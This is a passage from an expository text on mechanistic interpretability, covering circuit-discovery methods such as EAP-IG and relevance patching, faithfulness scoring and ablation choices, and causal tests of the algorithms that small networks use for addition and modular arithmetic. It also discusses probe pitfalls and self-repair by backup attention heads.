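Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and x and x′ are the token embeddings of those inputs. L is a loss, usually −M, so a positive score means corrupting the connection should hurt performance. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the toy model, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient of M is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4 and the estimated effect is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true value of 1.

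Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable as the loss. With this loss, plain EAP gives every connection a score of zero because it takes the gradient on the unpatched clean run. The divergence from the clean output is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero.

EAP-IG still estimates the effects of patching rather than measuring them. Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits reproduced the behaviour of the smallest GPT-2 at least as well as EAP's on six language tasks. On indirect object identification, however, circuits chosen by actual patching did clearly better than both.

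Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, and takes the same amount of compute. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules, such as treating a head's attention weights as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on indirect object identification, the correlation between estimated and real patching effects was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

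The table compares the costs for one pair of inputs. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Passes |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2 forward, plus 1 for each component |
| Path patching | 2 forward, plus 1 for each connection |
| Attribution patching, EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |

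### Cutting out a circuit and testing it

The scores rank the connections, but the researcher still has to decide how many to keep. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses EAP-IG and compares three cut-offs: the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest set that keeps more than 85% of the model's behaviour. A fixed share makes circuits from different tasks equal in size, while a performance threshold makes them similar in performance. Using both kinds of cut-off shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

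Hanna and colleagues rank connections by the absolute value of their scores, so that the circuit includes parts that work against the right answer. Taking only the highest-ranked connections can leave a head in the circuit with no connection leading into it. They instead build circuits with a greedy search, which gave more faithful results, and then remove dead ends. On a subject-verb agreement task, removing dead ends left nothing in EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 connections.

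To measure faithfulness, the researcher runs the clean input and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted run. The formula has the same form as the normalised effect:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the earlier example, a logit difference of 3.1 with only the circuit intact gives a score of (3.1 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.85. A score above 1 means that the logit difference in favour of the clean answer is larger with only the circuit intact than in the full model, often because the circuit leaves out components that reduce it. If the researcher uses a threshold to choose the circuit, the final score should come from new pairs.

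A high score doesn't show that the circuit contains everything relevant, because redundant components outside it may do the same job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore also ablates the circuit and checks that the behaviour disappears. Random sets of the same size provide a control. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, removing the circuit for indirect object identification reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Outperforming random sets is an easy test to pass, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 of its random counterparts.

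The baseline also affects what a score means. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a set of MLP neurons in the later layers of a language model doing arithmetic. It replaces the other late neurons' activations with their means but leaves every attention head and the first 16 layers' MLP neurons intact. A score of zero, however, corresponds to a model with all heads and neurons ablated. The intact heads and early layers could therefore lift the score above zero even if the tested set were empty. A better baseline would ablate only the late neurons.

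### How much the score depends on the procedure

Wang and others reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and others specified the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which matches the original claim more closely, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at the specified ones.

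How the score is calculated also matters. Wang and others divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a corrupted baseline. In the worked example this would give 3.1 / 4.0, or 78%, instead of 85%. The order of averaging can have a larger effect. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two questions are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing question by question first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite unlike the model on many questions. Kisako and colleagues, who average the ratios for individual pairs, warn that a small gap between the clean and corrupted results can inflate their scores.

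Newer work has found the same sensitivity to the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* tests its circuits by inserting activations from corrupted prompts. When the test inserted mean activations instead, two circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored 0.00, while one for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's connections, which suggests that small circuits are the most likely to fail.

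Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. With zero ablation, a circuit must include the parts that make the model output a name at all, whereas with mean ablation over similar sentences it needs only the parts that choose between names. For an adder, the researcher should decide before choosing an ablation whether the circuit must account for the model writing a digit at all or only for it writing 1 rather than 0. The researcher should also ablate connections when testing a claim about connections.

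Some recent studies test their results under more than one procedure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. Software makes such comparisons easier. CircuitKIT, a library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offers thirteen methods for finding circuits, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Six of the methods have been tested on several model families, but its version of RelP is not yet one of the six. Two of the six need no corrupted inputs, which helps when a task has no natural pairs.

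CircuitKIT reports faithfulness under several ablations and marks a score as invalid when the clean and corrupted results are too close. It also measures how much a circuit changes when the researcher repeats the search on a different sample of questions. For an adder, a sensible routine is to rank the connections with EAP-IG or RelP, confirm the highest-ranked ones with real patches in both directions, and then report the circuit's faithfulness under at least two ablations, with separate results for questions with and without long cascades.

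## Testing whether the components carry out the proposed algorithm

A circuit can reproduce most of a model's behaviour and still compute something other than the proposed algorithm. An interchange intervention tests the algorithm by replacing the value of one intermediate variable with its value from another input, then checking whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change. To test a carry, researchers copy the relevant activation from a donor question into the original one and compare the model's answer with the predicted answer. They also repeat the swap with a control donor, which should leave the answer unchanged.

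### Predicting the answer before the patch

Suppose that patching has shown that some activation matters for 555+448=1003, and the researcher thinks it holds the carry from the units column. The pairs built earlier for this question supply the donor, 555+444, which removes the carry, and the control, 555+447, which keeps it. If the patch stays in place while the model writes all four digits, each hypothesis about the activation gives its own pair of answers:

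| What the activation holds | Answer with donor 555+444 | Answer with donor 555+447 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry from the units column | 0993 | 1003 |
| The last digit of the units sum (SA) | 1009 | 1002 |
| The units digit of the second number | 0999 | 1002 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1003 | 1003 |

Only the carry hypothesis predicts 0993 with the first donor and 1003 with the control. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs and reports separately for donors and controls how often the model produced the predicted answer.

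A component often contributes to only one answer digit, because a left-to-right adder computes different digits at different token positions. The prediction then applies only to that digit.

### Modular addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for addition modulo 113 uses a different kind of intermediate variable. Their one-layer network, which had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, represented numbers as angles.

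Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa on a circle. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network needs no separate step for wrapping around at 113, because adding 113 to the total turns the angle by k full circles and leaves the point where it was. For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply these two values by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add the results:

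cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. The network does the same at several frequencies, meaning several values of k, and adds the results with a weight αₖ for each:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

Modulo 7, the calculation is small enough to do by hand. Take 5+4, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and the 4 at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn, which is where the 2 lies. The scores for k = 1 and k = 2, with equal weights, are:

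| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the score for 2 is only 0.38 higher than the scores for its neighbours. The second frequency gives those neighbours low scores and widens the gap to 1.60. Additional frequencies are needed much more modulo 113, where any single frequency leaves a gap of just 0.0015 between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

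### Removing frequencies from the network

A Fourier transform rewrites a set of numbers as a sum of waves, so a researcher can remove one frequency and leave the others alone. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies with substantial weight in the trained embedding. Later parts of the network used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

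A close fit shows only that the outputs match the formula, so the researchers changed the network in several ways and measured the loss each time. A model that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
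| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the cosines and sines | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the most informative. They show that the network works with only the ten directions and does worse than guessing without them. Some of the other changes reduced the loss by 70% or more, but the loss was already close to zero, so the improvement has no practical importance. The improvement does rule out the possibility that the network got much of its accuracy from something the formula leaves out. In a control for specificity, removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

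The same ablations helped explain why the network memorised its training questions early but began to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the intact network's training and test losses barely changed, but removing the five frequencies hurt performance on the training questions more and more. The network was therefore already coming to depend on the rotation algorithm before the test loss fell sharply.

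*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time and has no attention heads. Changing the network's weights showed that high accuracy depended on the Fourier frequencies, so transformers are not the only networks that use this kind of algorithm.

### The Clock and the Pizza

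These ablations show which quantities the output depends on, but they don't fully establish how the network adds two separate angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that there is more than one way. The algorithm above, which they called the Clock, has to multiply values from a by values from b, and attention makes this possible. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

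A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so its direction gives half of the summed angle. The neurons then double the angle using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for c at one frequency is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

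The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle, and the second is the Clock's score. Modulo 7, both 5+4 and 6+3 give 2, and with k = 1 a Clock would score this answer 1.00 in both cases. A Pizza would score it 0.90 for 5+4 but only 0.22 for 6+3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre of the circle. Other frequencies can compensate because they place the same two numbers at different positions on the circle.

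Zhong and colleagues tested the Clock and Pizza formulas on networks trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. In the network with fixed attention, they isolated one frequency at a time by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With one circle left, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a−b. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on a−b.

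Both networks answered every question correctly when left intact, so their answers alone could not have revealed the difference. A researcher who considered only the Clock could easily have mistaken the 75% for a fairly good fit. Comparing a formula with a rival is therefore more informative than checking whether it explains a large share of the variance.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had embeddings close enough to circles to count as circular. Among those with two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The researchers left the non-circular algorithms for later study.

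Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they appear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of one procedure related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency picks out a looser set of candidates, those near the right answer on that frequency's circle, and the output layer finds the candidate that all the frequencies support. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

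In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc that comes from averaging, whereas a Clock should produce a thin circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in both designs also tended to respond most strongly when a and b were nearly equal.

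This is good evidence that the two designs start in the same way, but it comes from the geometry of activations, not from patching. It also seems to conflict with an earlier measurement at the output. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean that the right answer's score depends less on a−b, Zhong and colleagues obtained 0.17 for their Pizza example and 0.85 for their Clock example. Both results could be right if the later weights cancel much of the dependence on a−b in networks with ordinary attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a related kind of cancellation, in which each neuron's contribution is biased, but the biases largely disappear when the network combines contributions from neurons with many frequencies and phases.

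Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The description "the network computes the cosine of w(a+b)" fits both the Clock and the Pizza, but adding "and the score does not depend on a−b" rules out the Pizza. An experimenter can avoid most of the confusion by stating the claim in terms of specific variables and predicted outputs.

### Following a carry to the answer

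In ordinary addition, the resolved carry, SV, was the variable that still lacked a successful causal test. In the 2026 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues ran the missing tests on four models. Two add six- and eight-digit numbers, and the other two, which they call mixed models, add and subtract numbers of those lengths.

Their interchange intervention changed only the carry that decides a particular answer digit. It flipped exactly the digits that should flip under the proposed algorithm, while patches from matched controls with the same deciding carry did not flip them. Path patching then showed that several attention heads move the carry to the position where the model computes the digit, and that MLP layers there combine it with the digit sum.

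The researchers also tested how those MLP layers treat the carry by moving the carry input gradually from its value for "no carry" to its value for "carry". The output switched abruptly from one digit to the next at a threshold, as expected if the layers treat the carry as a yes-or-no variable. This result held in addition models of five sizes and in both mixed models.

The algorithm seems to identify the right variables but not when the models compute them. In the algorithm, every carry is determined by the time the model reaches the "=" token. Probes suggested that the models do much of this work only when they are about to use the result, with a delay of two tokens in models for five and six digits and three tokens in models for eight. The experiments also did not establish that any single head selects the column that decides the carry, and in models for longer numbers the probes did not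 clearly show where the carry comes from.

### Keeping the circuit and removing everything else

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether the components they identified were enough to do the addition. They counted each head or MLP layer at each token position as a separate node. In a five-digit model, their map of the circuit contained 48 of the 152 nodes, and they ablated the others.

| Nodes kept | Accuracy retained, mean ablation | Accuracy retained, resample ablation |
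|---|---|---|
| The 48 nodes in the map | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 48 nodes chosen at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random set shows that keeping a third of the network is not enough in itself. But the drop from 0.94 to 0.62 is large. Resample ablation is the harsher test here because it inserts information from another question, which can disrupt the computation in the remaining nodes. The most likely explanation is that the map contains most of what the model needs for addition, but nodes outside it can still disrupt the answer through their connections. Reporting only the 0.94 would give too favourable an impression.

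The same test showed that the maps of the mixed models were incomplete. With mean ablation, the six-digit mixed model kept 0.89 of its accuracy on addition, but only about 0.5 on subtractions with a positive answer and 0.37 on those with a negative answer. For the eight-digit model, the figures were 0.92, 0.19 and 0.66. Both models still produced the correct sign every time, so they were still selecting the right operation but getting particular digits wrong.

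The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where those digits went wrong. They supply the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. For example, 52−17=35 borrows from the tens column, so its tens digit is 3, while 52−11=41 needs no borrow and its tens digit is 4. Patching the borrow information from the second question into the first should change the 3 to a 4. Patching it from 52−16, which also borrows, should leave the 3 unchanged.

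Quirke and colleagues ran this kind of test on their six-digit model. Patching three heads together flipped the digit every time, and patching them from a control with the same borrow never did. Patching any one of the heads alone had almost no effect. The original search had missed these redundant heads because it ablated nodes one at a time.

Restoring about ten such nodes to the circuit raised the accuracy retained on subtraction to at least 0.94. Adding random nodes instead made little difference until there were about 80 of them. In the eight-digit model a single head delivered the borrow, so redundancy can differ even between models that use the same algorithm. A weak effect from one head is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing, and a sufficiency test is a practical way to discover that a search has missed a group.

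The same problem can arise within an activation, as it does when the six-digit mixed model chooses between adding and subtracting. Replacing the full state that controls this choice changed a subtraction digit to the corresponding addition digit in 96% of cases, but no single direction within that state produced any change. If the researchers had tested only single directions, they might have concluded that the state did not control the choice.

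### Values that a probe can read but the output does not use

The opposite mistake is to credit a component with a calculation because its activations contain the result. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task in which this would have been very easy to do. Their model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. Positions count from zero on the right. The formula is

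answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 200, B = 8 and D = 2, the steps are 8² = 64, then 200/64 = 3.125, which rounds down to 3, and 3 mod 8 = 3. This matches the way 200 is written in base 8, which is 310.

The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers from different random seeds, which answered an average of 99.83% of held-out questions correctly. Linear probes recovered every step of the formula, with accuracy measured by R² (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). At the token for D, the probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and, slightly later in the network, N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. They recovered the final answer in the last layers at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94. The quantities therefore appeared in roughly the order a person would calculate them.

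A baseline linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for N/Bᴰ, so these quantities were much easier to read from the network's activations than from the inputs. But probes could also read the intermediate quantities in untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Since an untrained network has not learned to calculate anything, part of what the probes found must have come from the network's design and the structure of the questions.

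Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions take from the token for D. This token comes after N and B in the prompt, so its activations can contain information about all three. Blocking the output positions from attending to it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32.06%. The output depended mainly on attention to this token in the early layers, since blocking it in only the first two layers reduced accuracy to 73.08%, while blocking it in only the last six left accuracy at 99.75%.

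To find out what information passes along this route, the researchers patched it. An attention head uses vectors called keys to decide where to read and vectors called values for what it reads there. They replaced the keys and values at the token for D with those from a donor question, but only for reads by the output positions. The donor differed from the original question in N alone, in B alone or in D alone. Starting from N = 200, B = 8 and D = 2, whose answer is 3, two hypotheses give these predictions:

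| Donor differs in | Example donor (N, B, D) | Answer if the route carries N/Bᴰ | Answer if it carries only D | Measured share of donor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 400, 8, 2 | 6 | 3 | 0% |
| B | 200, 9, 2 | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| D | 200, 8, 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.84% |

The example questions are illustrations, and the last column averages the results across the three networks. The networks always kept their original answer when the donor differed in N or B, and switched to the donor's answer only when the donor differed in D. The route evidently carries the digit position and not the quotient, even though a probe can decode the quotient almost perfectly at the same token.

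Redundancy, which hid the effect of the subtraction heads, is an unlikely explanation here. Patching one source of the quotient might change nothing if the output also got it from other places, but the same patch controlled the answer almost completely when D differed, so the output clearly relies on this route. Patching only one early layer switched 67.63% of answers on average, ranging from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three networks, so the information about D reaches the output through more than one layer.

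A search for a smaller circuit gave consistent results. N, B and D reached the output mostly along separate routes and combined only there. The circuits kept about 20% of the possible attention links and still answered 93.40% of questions correctly.

Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quantities the probes found are not the main things that the tested routes carry to the output. They do not rule out that the model carries out the formula, because they did not work out what happens at the output positions, where it could still combine the three inputs in some structured way. They still consider the probes useful, since the probe results led to the hypothesis they then tested with patches.

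Probes and causal tests sometimes agree. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer model to calculate a² − b² modulo 113. The model could also calculate this as (a+b)(a−b). Both methods always give the same answer, so only the intermediate variables can distinguish them. Probes on the attention layer decoded a² and −b² with perfect accuracy but failed to decode a+b and a−b. Interventions on the same variables supported this result, some strongly and one weakly.

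In a second experiment, however, the results depended on the type of probe. Lepori and colleagues trained one model on two tasks. Both tasks required the remainder of a, but one also required the remainder of b and the other the remainder of c. Linear probes found only the variables each task needed. Nonlinear probes, which can do more calculation of their own, also reliably found the variable the task did not need. The researchers then located the weights that computed each variable. Ablating the weights for the shared variable destroyed performance on both tasks. Ablating those for a variable that only one task needed destroyed performance on that task but left some performance on the other.

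### What a complete verification contains

A convincing case that a circuit carries out an algorithm needs four kinds of evidence. For the claim that certain components compute and deliver the carry in an adder, they would be:

| Evidence | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the components singly and as a group | Digits that depend on the carry go wrong |
| Sufficiency | Keep the circuit and ablate everything else, using more than one kind of ablation | The model still answers correctly, including on long cascades |
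| Specificity | Patch from donors with a different carry and from controls with the same carry | The predicted digit appears with the first group and nothing changes with the second |
| Replication | Repeat the tests on models trained from other random seeds | The same variables pass, even if different heads hold them |

None of the studies above fully supplies all four. Nanda and colleagues have strong evidence of necessity and sufficiency, and their results were broadly consistent across different numbers of layers, prime moduli and amounts of training data. But ablating a frequency is a less specific test than changing the sum inside the network and predicting the new answer. Quirke and colleagues have the most specific evidence about the carry, but they ran their sufficiency tests on a single seed per model and question type. Darade and Thorat used three seeds throughout and found that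 17 of the 18 connections in their circuits appeared in all three, but they don't explain the last part of the computation.

Researchers replicating a result must also decide what has to stay the same. Quirke and colleagues found every sub-task of their algorithm in all 27 of their accurate models that only add or both add and subtract, but different heads perform a given sub-task in different models. A second team that looked for the carry in the same numbered head could easily miss it and wrongly conclude that the result had not replicated.

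The number of components can change while the algorithm stays the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, which determines how training errors change the weights. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the layer used about 254. Both versions learned the same Fourier-based algorithm, and their test accuracy differed by about two percentage points. Circuit size varied little between random seeds but a lot between learning rules, so even if a circuit looks the same across many seeds, its size may result from the training method those runs share.

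## Checking the assumptions before using the methods elsewhere

The methods used on adders depend on several properties of adders, any of which a larger model may lack. An experiment on such a model can still produce clear results that lead to the wrong conclusion. The table lists five assumptions behind the methods, with a test for each.

| Assumption | Why small adders tend to satisfy it | How it fails | Test |
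|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism handles every input in the task | The model learns one narrow task | One circuit merges several mechanisms | Find a circuit for each type of input and run it on the others |
| Changing one component reveals its contribution | The model has few components and little spare capacity | Redundant or backup components hide the effect | Ablate components in groups, or hold possible backups fixed |
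| Each variable occupies a subspace that a researcher can find | The variables are few, and their values are known for every input | The encoding is non-linear, or a flexible search fits a variable that the model doesn't use | Use new pairs, and repeat the search on an untrained model |
| Patched activations resemble states the model reaches by itself | Researchers can run all or most of the possible inputs and compare | The patch switches on a normally inactive pathway | Patch the whole component, then repeat the patch without the part that later weights ignore |
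| The evidence singles out one explanation | Rival algorithms are easy to write down | Several circuits or algorithms pass every test | Repeat the search, and test cases where the rivals disagree |

Adders also have computable answers, closely matched inputs and a fixed place to measure. Experimenters notice at once when one of these is missing, but the assumptions in the table can fail without visible signs.

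### One task, one mechanism

A circuit search usually scores every connection on each example, averages the scores over the data set and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Averaging makes sense only if the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it does not. They mixed equal parts of addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in box D. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of connections and measured faithfulness on each task.

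| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. But the circuit found with mixed data works on both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is therefore mostly a combination of two overlapping circuits, which we can't tell from its faithfulness scores.

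A single task might contain the same kind of mixture by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the underlying rule. For example, one variant of indirect object identification had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the test questions for other variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

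The 7 pairs, four from indirect object identification and three from entity binding, are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within a task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because a difficult variant may need everything an easy one needs and more. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but a circuit for adding two could not add three. Addition otherwise looked fairly uniform, with three of its five pairs transferring in both directions. But this is a small sample from one model, and addition circuits in large models can also vary with the number of digits.

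*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a partial reply, because it shows that a search can return different circuits for the same computation. The researchers chose a task with only one rule. When a five-token sequence repeats in the prompt, the model must copy the token that followed it the first time. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition with a natural mix. They ran the search three times per condition on each of five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

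The circuits differed slightly by band, but functional tests suggested that they were not specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. This gap is statistically reliable, and a researcher could easily mistake it for specialisation. But when the researchers took the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one band, accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. They also swapped internal states between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the donor came from the same band. Even repeated searches on one band found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections turned up in all three searches, although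 the resulting circuits performed equally well.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences where they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

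This weakens two kinds of evidence for separate mechanisms, though it does not refute Rai and colleagues, who varied sentence structure and difficulty as well as word frequency. Circuits that look different may do the same thing, and one-way transfer can occur without a second mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, probably because the circuits for rarer tokens were larger. This explanation does not apply to Rai and colleagues' 86 one-way pairs, because they compared circuits of equal size, but those pairs still need a further test, such as swapping internal states between variants.

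Researchers who don't know how to divide their examples can group them by attribution scores. Rai and colleagues recorded which connections mattered for each example, grouped examples with similar patterns and searched for a circuit in each group. For the 7 pairs with no transfer, the grouping separated the variants well. All of the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had told the algorithm how many groups to form, which made the task easier. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups did not differ more consistently than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest possible divisions, but researchers still need the transfer test to confirm them.

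### Separable components

Testing components one at a time assumes that each has a visible effect by itself. Suppose that heads A and B both send the carry to an MLP layer, which acts as an OR gate and writes the leading 1 if at least one signal arrives. The two heads are then interchangeable. In a second design, B is a backup that becomes active only when A's signal disappears. The table shows the logit difference at the leading digit, which is 4.0 when the carry arrives and −2.0 when it does not.

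| Intervention | Two interchangeable heads | A with B as backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ablate A | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ablate B | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its original value | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Ablate both | −2.0 | −2.0 |

In both designs, ablating either head alone has an effect of zero, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time would discard both heads. Ablating the two heads together has an effect of 6.0. Quirke and colleagues' first search missed the subtraction heads for much the same reason. Holding B fixed while ablating the other head distinguishes the two designs. If B is a backup, fixing it at its silent value prevents it from taking over, but if B was already sending the carry, it keeps sending it.

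Researchers call the backup's response self-repair. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) studies it in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, where heads known as name movers copy the correct name to the output. When an experimenter ablates the name movers, other heads take over. Philosophers call this structure preemption. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so simply comparing what happens with and without Suzy's throw suggests that her throw did nothing.

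The same comparison gives a misleading ranking in GPT-2. Patching the name movers with corrupted activations had an effect of 0.14, while patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. To correct for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some later components, called witnesses, at their clean values. For a set of components M and witnesses W, all on the clean prompt:

effect of M = output(M clean, W clean) − output(M corrupted, W clean)

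Nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so the method averages this effect over many choices of M and W. It ranked the primary heads, the name movers, above the backups, with average scores of 1.16 and 0.60.

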